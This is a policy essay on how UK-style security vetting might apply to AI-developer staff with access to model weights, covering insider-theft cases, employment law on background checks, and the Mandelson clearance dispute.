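An earlier case against technology company staff did end in a conviction. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* accuses Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah of obtaining private information about Twitter users, including critics of the Saudi government, and passing it to Saudi officials. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before anyone could arrest him, but a jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022. Prosecutors said that a Saudi official had recruited Abouammo with a luxury watch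 and hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the public case against him did not depend on a threat. The department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* also records a charge that he gave the FBI false documents about the payments.

Limits on access help however an outsider gains influence over an employee. Former OpenAI employees told Reuters that anyone who could see the company's code could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores and that the shared code store does not contain the model weights. If both accounts are right, someone who won over an ordinary engineer could have learned a great deal about the company's plans without getting a copy of a model.

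### Unvested shares

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in stages, often over four years. An employee who leaves early loses any unvested shares. Civil servants have pensions, but nothing comparable in size or timing.

A researcher with no debts and $12 million of unvested shares would raise no concerns in a DV financial review. The shares do make her safer in one respect. If the company caught her copying the weights, she would lose the shares as well as her job, so a thief with a modest budget could not tempt her.

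The same shares make her easier to coerce. If she has a secret that would get her dismissed, such as a false qualification on her application, anyone who discovers it can threaten her with the loss of $12 million. A company makes this worse if it dismisses people for concealing minor matters. It would do better to tell staff they can correct an old lie within a fixed period without losing their shares, unless the lie hid something serious.

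The shares do not protect her against a rich buyer either. Rival companies routinely compensate recruits for the shares they give up. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his description of the offers. A state that wanted a frontier model could match such sums and present the money as an ordinary salary from a new company.

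Unvested shares can also keep an employee who poses a security risk at a company after he has decided to leave. According to prosecutors, Alfozan had agreed in May that Saudi Arabia needed him more, and was staying at OpenAI only until his stock vested. A developer cannot know which employees are doing this, but it knows when their shares vest. Shortly before a large vesting date, it could review weight access for everyone in the same role and ask them about outside roles and offers.

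### Outside investments and rival offers

Alfozan also had an outside role that anyone could have looked up. In February 2025, five months before he joined OpenAI, the Saudi venture capital firm RAED Ventures announced him as one of its roughly 20 venture partners. A venture partner usually works part-time, finding startups for a fund to invest in, often in return for a share of the profits. The firm's website listed a Saudi prince as a fellow partner, but nobody has accused the prince or the firm of wrongdoing. OpenAI did not tell *Fortune* whether it lets staff hold outside investment roles or provide its conflict-of-interest policy.

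A role with an investment fund gives an engineer a financial reason to learn his employer's plans. If an OpenAI engineer learns that the company is about to release a product that will ruin a start-up, he can steer the fund away from it. He does not need the weights to do this, and most people who invest in their friends' companies do nothing improper. But the role also puts him in regular contact with investors who would value the weights, and gives them a legitimate reason to pay him.

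Conflicts of this kind also arise in government vetting, but seldom with so much money involved or so many rivals bidding for the same people. A British civil servant who wants to join a private company may need permission under the business appointment rules, and officials can impose a waiting period. A developer in California cannot delay a researcher's move to a rival in this way, because the state's courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

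A rival job offer therefore cannot count as improper influence on its own. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him. A crude reading of the criterion would have classed them all as security risks, because they were strongly attached to one person and had another employer ready to take them.

Foreign state funding is also a poor test of whether a prospective employer is suspect. Suppose a start-up backed by a Gulf sovereign wealth fund is courting an engineer who has weight access, and has bought him two dinners and offered to make him chief scientist. If that backing were enough to make the start-up suspect, OpenAI and Anthropic would be suspect too. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, put money into OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025.

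The start-up's requests are more informative. A normal recruiter wants him to leave soon and bring his skills. His employer should worry if the founders want details of unreleased models, pay him as a consultant before he resigns, ask him to stay in his job for another six months, or tell him to keep the relationship secret. Linwei Ding's case had some of these features, since he was raising money for one Chinese company and running another while Google still employed him.

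The duty to report should be based on those signs. It would cover requests for confidential information, any payment or gift from a prospective employer, and any approach by a government or its representatives. The engineer would then have to report the offer of a consultancy fee but not the dinners. Requiring staff to report every recruiter's message would produce thousands of useless reports and let managers punish people for looking for another job.

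When an employee with access to model weights accepts a job elsewhere, the developer should remove that access the same day. The employee will have a reason to hide the new job if disclosing it also means losing pay or shares due to vest the next month. Paying the employee through the notice period, and letting shares vest during it, would cost the developer little compared with the risk of leaving someone able to copy the model while they wait for their shares or pay.

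### What to ask people with weight access

Most of the UK questions can be used in some form, but those about money and outside interests need the most changes. The table gives a version of each question for staff who can access model weights.

| UK vetting topic | Version for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Debts and unpaid bills | Keep. Ask technicians and contractors as well as researchers, and ask about the cause and the repayment plan. |
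| Spending beyond income | Rewrite. Ask about large gifts, loans and payments that did not come from salary, share sales or family. |
| Private matters somebody could exploit | Keep, but let an interviewer outside the company ask, and report only the safeguards needed. |
| People with significant influence | Narrow. Ask about partners, relatives and close contacts who work for rivals or foreign governments. |
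| Conflicts of interest | Expand. Require staff to declare outside roles and AI investments, and to report offers that come with payments or requests for confidential information. |

Staff should answer the last three questions every year, because outsiders usually start approaching an employee after she has acquired something they want. An employee who promptly reports an approach should keep her job and, where possible, her access. Companies often quietly move her to other work instead, as a precaution. Her colleagues will notice, and will then have a good reason not to report approaches made to them.

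## Dishonesty, unreliability and what an employer may ask

The two remaining grounds for refusing a UK clearance, dishonesty and unreliability, concern a person's own conduct, whoever else is involved. A dishonest employee says something she knows to be false or hides something she has a duty to disclose. Unreliability covers carelessness, poor judgement and disregard for rules, all of which a truthful person can show.

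Officials seldom have to distinguish dishonesty from unreliability, because either can justify refusing clearance. A developer has more reason to, because the remedies differ. A careless engineer may improve with training, or the company can narrow her permissions and have a colleague check her work. Lying undermines the other checks, because questions about debts, outside jobs and foreign contacts depend on truthful answers.

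The same act can show either unreliability or dishonesty, depending on what the person knew. A colleague at Google scanned Linwei Ding's badge while Ding was in China. If the colleague thought he was doing a friend a small favour, he disregarded a security rule, but if he knew that Ding was away and wanted to hide it, he took part in a deception. Google could only have found out which by asking him.

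### The evidence officials use

The first source is the employer's own files, where the Cabinet Office tells officials to look for disciplinary action over dishonesty, abuse of trust or carelessness. Police records can also provide evidence of dishonesty or unreliability. A fraud conviction suggests dishonesty, while a string of drink-driving convictions points more to poor judgement.

A mismatch between an applicant's answers and official records may be an innocent mistake, so officials ask about it before calling it a lie. Unpaid bills and excessive spending count here as signs of poor judgement, even if there is no risk that the person will sell secrets for money. "Serious physical or psychological disorders" are also listed, but only where they affect security. An illness that causes severe lapses of judgement might affect it, but well-managed depression normally would not.

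In the baseline standard, the UK government also tells departments to consider false claims on a CV, qualifications that nobody can confirm, unexplained gaps, false references, referees who don't respond, evasiveness and past dismissals. An ordinary personnel department can check most of these without help from MI5.

Seriousness, repetition, age and openness affect the weight of all this evidence, but openness works differently for unreliability and dishonesty. An engineer who reports her own mistake will probably report the next one, and that is most of what a security team needs from her. A liar who confesses only after he is caught gives much weaker evidence that he will be open in future. UK Security Vetting tells applicants that the things they are ashamed of usually have little or no security significance, but that it may refuse or later withdraw a clearance if they lie or withhold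 information.

### Why these grounds suit a developer

Dishonesty and unreliability transfer best of all the UK criteria. An employer can see the conduct in its own access logs, expense claims and disciplinary files. The conduct also matters whether or not the country is under threat, since an engineer who shares passwords exposes the weights to a commercial thief as much as to a spy. And an employee can answer an allegation about what she did on a particular day much more easily than a suspicion about her loyalties.

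Google did not need a security service's help to discover Ding's concealed companies, faked office attendance and false statement about deleting files, but it discovered most of them too late.

An omission is dishonest only if the employer had a right to the information. An applicant who conceals a pregnancy or union membership from a prying manager had no duty to disclose it. If a company asks improper questions and then punishes evasive answers, it is treating evasion that it provoked as evidence of dishonesty.

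### Beliefs, maturity and broken rules

Two items on the Cabinet Office's list of personal factors fit badly with a test of conduct. One is "extreme beliefs", which a developer should leave out for the reasons that apply to subversion. The other is "lack of maturity", which describes an impression rather than an act, and which a manager can apply to anyone who is young, blunt or unlike himself.

AI developers hire many people in their twenties. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects workers of any age, so a 24-year-old who lost access to model weights for "immaturity" might have a claim. She would have no such claim under California's age discrimination law, which protects only people aged 40 and over. The company can avoid the problem by instead recording what she did, such as "posted a screenshot of an unreleased model", which she can dispute and another reviewer can weigh.

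The criterion of disregard for rules is harder to apply fairly at a start-up, where managers may reward rule-breaking. Suppose an engineer bypasses the two-person approval rule to save a failing training run, and his manager thanks him in front of the team. A year later he criticises the company's safety record, and the security team cites the bypass as evidence that he is unreliable. He did break the rule, but the company approved at the time and objected only after his criticism.

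A developer can guard against this by counting only breaches of written rules that it enforces against everyone, and by recording them when they happen. The record should include the manager's response. If other engineers did the same thing and kept their access, the company has no good reason to single one out. It might also discover that its approval rule is unworkable at night, which would be more useful to know than that one engineer broke it.

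Losing access should not automatically mean losing the job. *Security clearance and your workforce* (2026), written for defence suppliers by the British law firm HCR Law, points out that the facts behind a lost clearance, such as financial difficulty, may not be misconduct, or may not be serious enough to justify dismissal. The firm advises employers to make clearance an express condition of the contract for posts that need it. A developer could do the same for weight access, and could move a careless but honest engineer to work that doesn't involve the weights.

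### What an employer may collect

A company can easily observe most of the relevant conduct once someone works there. Earlier conduct is harder to observe because the law restricts what an employer may ask and where it may look. The table compares the main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Government vetting | UK employer | California employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent or old convictions | Officials ask about all convictions and check police records | For most jobs, may ask only about unspent convictions | May ask only after a conditional offer, and must ignore dismissed or sealed convictions |
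| Credit history | Officials check it from SC upwards and review all finances for DV | May check if the post justifies it | May check only for certain posts, including those with access to trade secrets |
| Health | Officials consider what affects security | May ask very little before an offer, and afterwards only what the job justifies | May ask nothing before a conditional offer, and afterwards only what relates to the job |
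| Social media | Some enhanced clearances include an internet questionnaire | May search public posts if it tells applicants | May read public posts but not ask for passwords or private content |
| Polygraph | Not one of the standard checks | No specific ban, but hard to justify | Almost never lawful for applicants |
| Outside investigators | Officials interview referees for DV | May hire them, subject to data protection law | May hire them with written notice and permission, and must supply a copy on request |

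The state and a British company differ most in how they may treat spent convictions. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises businesses, explains in *Employment Screening* (2023) that an applicant normally need not mention a spent conviction, and that hiding one is not a lawful reason to reject him. If he volunteers it, the employer cannot act on it. Some occupations are exempt, such as medicine, accountancy and air traffic control, but engineers who look after model weights are not.

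A national security exemption allows questions about spent convictions, but only from the Crown, certain named bodies, or people asking on their behalf. The Scottish version, in *The Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 (Exclusions and Exceptions) (Scotland) Order 2013* (2013), names the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the Civil Aviation Authority and a few others, but no AI developer.

The exemption for acting on a spent conviction has broader wording. *The Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 (Exceptions) Order 1975 (Amendment)* (2013) lifts the ban on excluding someone for "any action taken for the purpose of safeguarding national security", and does not limit this to officials. A British developer might therefore argue that it could lawfully act on a spent conviction even though it had no right to ask about it. Testing this argument in court would be risky, because the company would have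 to show that it was safeguarding national security and not just protecting its product.

Employers sometimes try to avoid these limits by making applicants request their own police files and hand them over. In Britain this is a criminal offence unless the employer is entitled to the information. For most posts, the proper check is a basic certificate, which lists only unspent convictions.

Financial checks are less useful to a private employer than they sound. NPSA doesn't regard them as a core part of screening, but recommends them for sensitive posts. A British employer's search usually shows court judgments and insolvencies but not credit card debt. A California employer can use credit reports only if the post falls under an exception to a general ban. The exceptions in the California Legislature's *AB 22* (2011) include managerial posts and posts with access to information that is valuable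 because it is secret, provided the employer makes reasonable efforts to protect it. Unreleased model weights seem to fit this description. The exception depends on access, so it should cover a storage technician as well as a chief scientist. The employer must tell each person in writing which exception it relies on.

The Equality Act generally forbids employers to ask about health before offering a job, but it exempts vetting applicants "for reasons of national security". A private developer might try to rely on this exemption, as with spent convictions, but it would gain little because an occupational health doctor can ask about health after the offer.

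NPSA tells employers to search only public material online, to have a justifiable reason, and never to base a decision on the results alone, since an account may belong to somebody with the same name. California's Labor Code goes further and forbids employers to ask applicants for their passwords or make them open their personal accounts in front of an interviewer. It makes an exception for investigating misconduct by an employee.

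In the United States, the federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to give job applicants polygraph tests. Under the Act, an employer investigating a specific loss, such as one from industrial espionage or sabotage, may ask an employee it reasonably suspects to take a test. A developer whose weights had disappeared could perhaps use this exception, but California forbids employers to require the test, so a suspect there could decline.

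Data protection law applies to everything a British developer collects. The company needs a lawful reason for each check, must tell applicants about it, and may keep the results only as long as it needs them. An applicant's consent is a weak basis, since he can hardly refuse if he wants the job. He can also ask for a copy of what the company holds about him. The law makes exceptions for confidential references and, where necessary, for national security. California's consumer privacy law gives job applicants a broadly similar right to see their data.

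### The dispute over California's background-check law

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates reports by outside investigators on a person's character, reputation and way of life. It governs many of the checks that AI developers based in the state might want.

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1786.16* requires an employer to notify the person before ordering such a report, in a document that contains only the notice. The notice must name the investigators and describe the nature and scope of their work. The person must agree in writing and can tick a box on the form to request a copy, which the employer must send within three business days of receiving the report. A person can sue a company that breaches their rights under the Act for at least $10,000, except in a class action.

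Because of this right to a copy, Lyons (2026) asked Congress in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* to override the state law and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence. A company cannot tell whether a new engineer draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. Lyons worries that if investigators find signs of one, the engineer can read their report, learn what they know and warn whoever pays him.

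But the Act still leaves a company some room. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1786.10* explicitly lets investigators withhold their sources, other than public records and commercial databases, unless the person sues. Even so, a detail that only one former colleague knew would identify her.

The notice and copy duties also do not apply if an employer orders the report because it suspects wrongdoing. Hiding an outside job that the company requires staff to declare probably counts as wrongdoing, though merely having a foreign business contact does not. A developer with a clear declaration rule could therefore investigate an employee secretly once it had evidence that he had broken the rule. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), an employment law guide, some duties still apply if the company then acts against him. Lyons's complaint is strongest for applicants, because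 a company rarely suspects them of anything specific.

The Act's biggest gap is work that a company does itself. It covers a company's own staff only when they collect certain public records, such as convictions, lawsuits and tax liens. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1786.53* requires the company to give the person a copy of the record within seven days unless he has waived that right. If the company decides against him because of the record, it must give him a copy even if he waived the right. An in-house analyst who reads patents, company registers and conference programmes is not producing a report under the Act. A developer could hire investigators to gather facts, give the applicant those facts if he asks, and have its own staff judge what they mean. The privacy law might still entitle him to see some of that analysis.

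To keep the reports secret, Congress would have to amend the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act as well as override the California Act. The federal Act requires most employers to give a person a copy of a background report before rejecting him because of it, and its national security exception applies only to federal agencies.

Companies have reasons besides legal compliance to keep the disclosure duties. Investigators confuse people who share a name, especially when searching for Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet, because many different names end up with the same spelling. The applicant is often the only person who can say that a company director in Shenzhen with the same name is somebody else. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1786* gives identity theft as a reason for sending people their reports, because victims may not know for years that someone has used their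 name.

The British construction blacklist shows what can happen without such duties. The workers never saw the cards Ian Kerr kept on them, so nobody corrected the guesses those cards contained. A secret report on an AI researcher's foreign contacts could also contain guesses that nobody corrects.

Just Security proposes a narrower override than Lyons does, limited to the procedural duties and to defined sensitive AI roles. If Congress adopted it, people with access to model weights would be an obvious group to include. Even then, an applicant should get a summary of the concern and a chance to answer it before the company decides. Lyons told senators that any response should target the Chinese party-state and not Chinese people, but a researcher who cannot see a mistaken report about her cannot show that she isn't working for the party-state.

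### One applicant and three employers

Suppose a 29-year-old engineer applies for a job maintaining the storage that holds a model's weights. Eight years ago a court fined him for stealing a phone. Two years ago a web-hosting company dismissed him after seven weeks because he had given a colleague his administrator password. He mentions neither on his application, and he stretches the dates of his previous job to cover the seven weeks.

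If the post required SC, he would have to declare spent convictions as well as unspent ones on the security questionnaire. Officials would find the theft in police records. A small fine from eight years ago would probably not matter much by itself, but his failure to declare it would. He might say he thought a spent conviction no longer counted, which is a common belief and true of most jobs, and officials would have to decide whether to believe him.

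They would be less likely to excuse the dates. The baseline standard covers three years of employment, and departments can confirm that history from tax records, which would show his job at the hosting company. Officials could then interview him about it. The civil service also shares a register of staff dismissed for internal fraud and bars them from participating departments for five years. He would not be on it, since he worked for a private company and sharing a password is not fraud. If officials refused him, he could not use the vetting appeals route, because he is not yet an employee.

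A private AI developer in London would receive a basic criminal record certificate with nothing on it. The man has not lied to this employer about the theft, because the law lets him answer as though it had never happened. If a manager found an old newspaper report of the case, she would normally have to disregard it.

The London developer can still discover the dismissal. It can ask him to list every job he held in the past three years and explain why he left each one. His previous employer may say nothing about his character, since many British companies confirm only dates and job titles for fear of being sued. But the dates it gives differ from his by seven weeks, which is enough to reveal a problem. The developer should ask him about the difference before drawing a conclusion. Once he admits the dismissal, it can lawfully consider both the shared password and the false dates.

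Now suppose everything happened in California and the developer is in San Francisco. The developer cannot ask him about convictions until it has made a conditional offer. An outside agency cannot report this conviction, because it is more than seven years old. A state appeal court ruling on Counsel Stack (2022) contrasts this limit with federal law, which lets agencies report convictions of any age. The limit does not apply to employers that a government regulator explicitly requires to check for older records, but no regulator requires this of AI developers.

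The company's own staff might find the theft in court files. If a court had since dismissed the conviction, as California now does automatically for many minor offences, the company would have to ignore it. Otherwise it would have to consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and how relevant it is to the job. Before rejecting him for it, the company would have to send him the record and give him at least five business days to respond.

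The San Francisco developer could itself phone his previous employer and discover the false dates without triggering the background-check law. If it paid investigators to interview his former managers, he would be entitled to their report. Giving him the report would do the company little harm, since he already knows why he was dismissed. It might help him if a former manager had confused him with the colleague who used the password.

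All three can therefore find out about the password and the false dates, which are much better evidence of how he would treat model weights than a stolen phone is. Sharing the password was recent and directly relevant, but he did it once, and plenty of good engineers have done the same. The false dates are worse because he chose to deceive the company that was deciding whether to trust him. A developer could reasonably hire him for other work and reconsider weight access after a year if he explains the dates fully the first time someone asks, but should turn him down if he invents another story.

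## Who decides, and what only the state can supply

The person deciding whether to believe the engineer's explanation for his false dates may well be someone who badly needs the post filled. The UK government deals with this by splitting the work between two bodies. UK Security Vetting (UKSV) searches the records, carries out any interviews and recommends an outcome. The department that owns the risk, meaning the one that would answer for any damage, then makes the decision.

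Some departments had already given up part of that freedom before 2026. Catherine Little, the senior civil servant responsible for UKSV, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that she had only ever worked in departments that had to accept UKSV's recommendations (*Work of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026). The Foreign Office was one of several exceptions, known as "make recommendation" departments. It got this status when the government centralised vetting from 2017, because almost all its posts need Developed Vetting (DV) and it handles many cases. The Ministry of Defence did not have the same freedom.

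Ministers hold the department responsible under either arrangement. In June, Jarvis (2026) told an MP in *Public Appointments* that accountability for appointments and their vetting risks "remains with the relevant department". By then no department could grant a clearance against UKSV's advice, so they were accountable for decisions they only partly controlled.

### Why a company cannot grant a clearance

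Under the Cabinet Office's 2018 policy, only government departments, agencies, the armed forces and police forces may make vetting decisions. A company can employ cleared staff but cannot clear them itself, so an AI developer that wanted SC or DV for its engineers would need one of these bodies to decide each case.

A defence contractor holds a ministry's secrets, so that ministry is the obvious body to decide who is cleared. Model weights belong to the developer, so no department is automatically responsible for the risk of losing them. Ministers would have to give a department that responsibility, and it would be blamed if someone it cleared stole the weights.

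The developer would also lose some control over its staffing. It could not overturn a refusal, and it would probably learn only the outcome, so it would not know whether officials were worried about an engineer's debts or his family connections. It could still deny a cleared person access to the weights for its own reasons.

### Records and secrecy

The most obvious thing only the state can supply is information from MI5's files. The Security Service Act 1989 allows MI5 to disclose information for use in employment decisions only under arrangements approved by a Secretary of State. An MI5 officer therefore cannot warn a developer about an applicant outside those arrangements. The construction blacklist, to which police Special Branch officers supplied information, shows why the restriction exists.

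The state can also act on information without revealing its source. In 2006 the Home Office withdrew the clearance of Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, after police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation. Nobody suggested that Tariq had been involved. When he brought a discrimination claim, the Home Office wanted the employment tribunal to hear some of its evidence without him or his lawyers. A special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who cannot discuss the secret evidence with the claimant, would represent his interests. The Supreme Court allowed this procedure in 2011.

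A private developer that refused someone because of a confidential tip would be in a much weaker position than the state. That person could request the data the company held about them, and a tribunal could order the company to hand over relevant documents. Unless the government took an interest in the case, nobody would ask for a closed hearing on the company's behalf. The company might then have to reveal its source or drop its defence.

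Secrecy protects the applicant as well. Sir Oliver Robbins, the former head of the Foreign Office, told MPs in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Work of the FCDO* (2026) that vetting depends on candidates knowing the government will respect their confidences. He would not say whether Peter Mandelson's file contained anything that was not already public. The protection is imperfect, since *The Guardian* published UKSV's conclusion about Mandelson in April 2026. But few companies restrict access to personnel files as tightly as the government restricts access to these. Little, who runs the department that UKSV belongs to, said she had never seen such a vetting form before that year, and that most senior civil servants never do.

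### Appeals

Existing staff and contractors who lose an internal appeal can go to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel. The panel looks at the case afresh and sends its recommendation to the head of the department, who can reject it. Outsiders review the panel from time to time. For the *2019 Tailored Review of the Security Vetting Appeals Panel*, Baume (2019) consulted its chair, its members and others who deal with it. Sir Alex Allan carried out an earlier review.

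Outside job applicants cannot use this route, presumably because there are so many of them and they lose a possible job rather than a career. Staff of the intelligence agencies cannot use it either, but they can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about those agencies, in secret where necessary.

The courts fill only some of the gap. An employment tribunal can hear an applicant's claim that a refusal was discriminatory, but not that it was merely mistaken. An employee who loses her job along with her clearance may also be able to claim unfair dismissal. In judicial review, the High Court asks whether the decision was lawful, rational and fairly made, and judges are reluctant to substitute their own view of a security risk. Judicial review applies to public bodies, so an engineer could seek it if a government department refused her clearance for work at an AI developer,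 but almost certainly not if the developer refused her under its own policy.

A developer that vets its own staff would therefore have to create its own appeal process. The people hearing the appeal should not have recruited, investigated or managed the employee, and at least the chair should come from outside the company. The employee needs a written summary of the concern, time to answer it and a decision with reasons.

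The panel's findings should also bind the company. The government's panel only advises, but a minister who ignores its advice can be questioned in Parliament, whereas a chief executive answers mainly to directors and shareholders. The company could still decide how many people need access to the weights, as long as it didn't exclude anyone because of a suspicion the panel had rejected. Several developers might share a panel to save money, but they should not share its files, because that would come close to creating an industry blacklist.

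### The clearance of Peter Mandelson

The Mandelson case tested an arrangement in which one body recommends and another decides. On 20 December 2024, Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government announced that Peter Mandelson, a former cabinet minister, would become ambassador to Washington. Simon Case, who was head of the civil service until that month, had advised that developed vetting (DV) should come before any announcement.

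Officials then had to decide whether a member of the House of Lords needed vetting. Robbins, who took over the Foreign Office a month later, heard that the Cabinet Office had thought it unnecessary and that his predecessor had insisted. But Little found emails in which the Cabinet Office advised the Foreign Office to seek DV. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026), a summary of the Foreign Office's later account, officials in both departments questioned the need before agreeing on 23 December that the peer should have it. Meanwhile, the Foreign Office gave the peer an exemption that let him enter its main building unaccompanied and see information up to SECRET.

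UKSV sent the Foreign Office a summary of about ten pages on 28 January 2025. It rated the case a "high concern" and recommended "clearance denied or withdrawn". It also called the case "very borderline" and recommended robust risk management.

Ian Collard, the Foreign Office's director responsible for security, did not read the summary. His team briefed him orally, and he briefed Robbins orally on 29 January. Robbins told the Foreign Affairs Committee he had understood that UKSV was leaning towards refusal in a borderline case, and that the department's own security staff believed they could manage the risks. The Foreign Office granted the clearance with conditions. Its email recording the decision listed some conditions but did not describe the risks they were meant to address.

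MPs struggled to understand how "denied" had become "borderline". UKSV had used both words, so the briefing may have been closer to the document than the ticked boxes suggest. But the formal recommendation was to refuse clearance, and two senior officials approved it without reading the ten-page document. Robbins defended this as normal, because government guidance keeps vetting findings within the security teams except in "wholly exceptional circumstances". That rule protects applicants' privacy, but here it also kept the written recommendation from the most senior official involved in the decision.

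The prime minister's office pressed for a result throughout January. Robbins said it asked only when the clearance would come through, never whether it would. Collard felt pressure to be quick but does not think it influenced his professional judgement. He may be sincere, but people are not good at detecting such influence in themselves. Little said she had found no document formally confirming pressure on that scale. In July 2026 the MPs concluded that the prime minister's office had "essentially forced" the appointment on the Foreign Office, according to The Standard's *Mandelson appointment as US envoy disastrous for UK committee*.

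Starmer dismissed Mandelson in September 2025, after newly released emails showed how close Mandelson had been to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Robbins says he was told that the risks identified in vetting did not relate to Epstein. If so, following UKSV's advice would have kept Mandelson out of Washington, but his dismissal does not show that UKSV's concerns were right.

The disagreement came to light more than a year after the decision, and only because the Commons had demanded the government's papers on the appointment. Little asked Robbins for the vetting summary in mid-March 2026, and he refused. She then took the unusual step of asking UKSV for it. She read it on 25 March and told the prime minister on 14 April, after taking legal and other advice. Starmer dismissed Robbins within days. Robbins applied for judicial review in July, arguing that there had been no fair procedure, according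 to Morning Star's *Sacked Foreign Office chief applies for judicial review* (2026).

On 17 April the government suspended the Foreign Office's power to depart from UKSV's recommendations. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Dame Antonia Romeo DCB* (2026) records that the government later extended the suspension to every department until Sir Adrian Fulford completes his review of the vetting system. Candidates for politically appointed diplomatic posts must now pass vetting before the government announces their names.

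The Foreign Office has gone against UKSV's recommendation in cases other than Mandelson's. It had no comprehensive figures, but told MPs that this happened more than once a month, which it called "unusual but not exceptional". This is probably a small share of its decisions, as thousands of its staff hold DV. The department seems to have had no special procedure for these cases. Beyond the Vote's *Response from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026) says that the department followed the Cabinet Office's general policy, and that the "internal guidance" Robbins had mentioned was ordinary advice to staff on managing risks.

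The conditions attached to the clearance may have failed as well. After the government released more papers in November 2026, Dame Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, asked what meetings and information officials had actually kept from Mandelson. In the committee's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026), she says he kept consulting staff from Global Counsel, the advisory firm he co-founded. She also asks why he could attend unrecorded meetings with the software company Palantir, a Global Counsel client, while he still held a stake in Global Counsel.

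An AI developer could enforce conditions on its staff more easily than the government could on an ambassador. The developer can set its storage system to block copying of a file until a second person approves, whereas nobody can listen to all of an ambassador's conversations.

### The Fulford review

Fulford's review had not appeared by 26 November 2026, more than seven months after the government announced it, and there was no sign of it in the first days of December, so his findings are unknown. When the government replied to the MPs' report in October, it deferred to Fulford instead of responding to their recommendations on vetting, according to the UK Parliament news page. Thornberry now calls the missing report "a real barrier to progress".

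The government will publish only a summary of Fulford's review, and the full report will go to the Cabinet Secretary and the security minister (Jarvis, 2026, *Government Departments*). The review covers the whole DV process, including cases where departments went against UKSV's advice, so Fulford could recommend restoring their power to do so, abolishing it or attaching conditions to it. A developer designing its own procedure now would be unwise to treat the suspension of that power as the government's settled view.

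### The star researcher

Suppose a developer recruits a researcher whose methods could put its next model six months ahead of its rivals. The developer's security reviewer finds that the researcher has received payments from a foreign company, which she will not explain, and recommends against giving her access to the model weights. The head of research says the project cannot go ahead without her, and the chief executive has to decide.

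If the executive refuses, the company immediately loses the six months, and everyone in the building knows why. If he approves, there will probably be no theft, and the company may never discover one if it happens. Much of the harm from a theft would also fall on people outside the company. Even an honest executive would therefore be inclined to find the risk manageable.

The reviewer is also in a weaker position than a UKSV officer. Nobody at the Foreign Office could dismiss the person who recommended refusing Mandelson clearance, or decide his bonus. The developer's reviewer works for the chief executive, and after losing a few such arguments he may start recommending only what he expects the chief executive to accept, which would leave no record of disagreement.

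The same executive may be too strict with other people. Refusing weight access to an engineer who keeps criticising the company's safety record does the company little harm, and may even be convenient. A developer that vets its own staff is therefore liable to be lenient with people it needs and harsh with people it finds annoying, whatever the evidence about them.

A company can fix some of this with little effort. Nobody who recruited the researcher, or whose project depends on her, should decide on her access. Whoever decides should read the assessment rather than hear about it, and write down the reasons for any departure from it. The company should count those departures, which the Foreign Office did not do, and show each one to directors who have no part in hiring. It should also wait for the decision before announcing that she will lead a project that needs weight access, because reversing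 a public announcement is embarrassing.

These rules would not remove the conflict of interest, because the directors also want the company to win. Only a decision-maker who loses nothing if the project is late could remove it, and for a British developer the state is the most obvious candidate.

### What the employer knows

There is a good reply to this, and Robbins made a version of it. He said that UKSV supplies findings and the department decides whether it can manage the risk in a particular post, so UKSV does not "fail" a Foreign Office candidate and the department does not "overrule" UKSV. The department's security staff had long experience of the kinds of risk UKSV had identified and were in constant contact with the vetting officers.

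An AI developer could make the same argument at least as strongly. A vetting officer may not know whether an engineer needs a colleague's approval to copy the weights, and that could matter more than anything in the engineer's bank statements. The company sees how he behaves every day, and it can move him to another team, cut the length of his access from a year to a week, or monitor one system more closely.

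An outside agency has biases too, because people will blame it for clearing a spy but hardly anyone will notice if it refuses a hundred harmless engineers. If its advice is binding, it may therefore refuse too many borderline cases. A department that makes the final decision can correct for this, because it also suffers if the post stays empty.

The employer mostly knows about the post and the safeguards. It is no better placed than others to judge whether unexplained foreign payments are sinister, and it has a strong reason to hope they are not. A sensible division would make the outside assessor's refusal binding only on whether a researcher may copy, alter or release weights without a second person. The company would decide everything else, including whether to redesign the job so that the researcher does not need that ability. This would have been little use to the Foreign Office, because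 an ambassador's job can hardly be divided in this way, but much AI research can be done on a model whose files the researcher cannot move.

### Delay

Relying on state vetting also means waiting for it. The *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that UKSV had repeatedly underperformed and missed targets. UKSV had introduced a plan in 2022 to stabilise its service, but the National Audit Office warned that delays could still prevent departments from doing their work, including on national security. The National Audit Office had also investigated vetting in 2018.

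Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was not convinced that the government's plans to reform vetting were more likely to succeed than earlier failed attempts. It asked for a realistic completion date and interim milestones for each new level of vetting, according to techUK's *Committee of Public Accounts publish report*. Vetting performance has improved since then, but Developed Vetting (DV) can still take more than six months.

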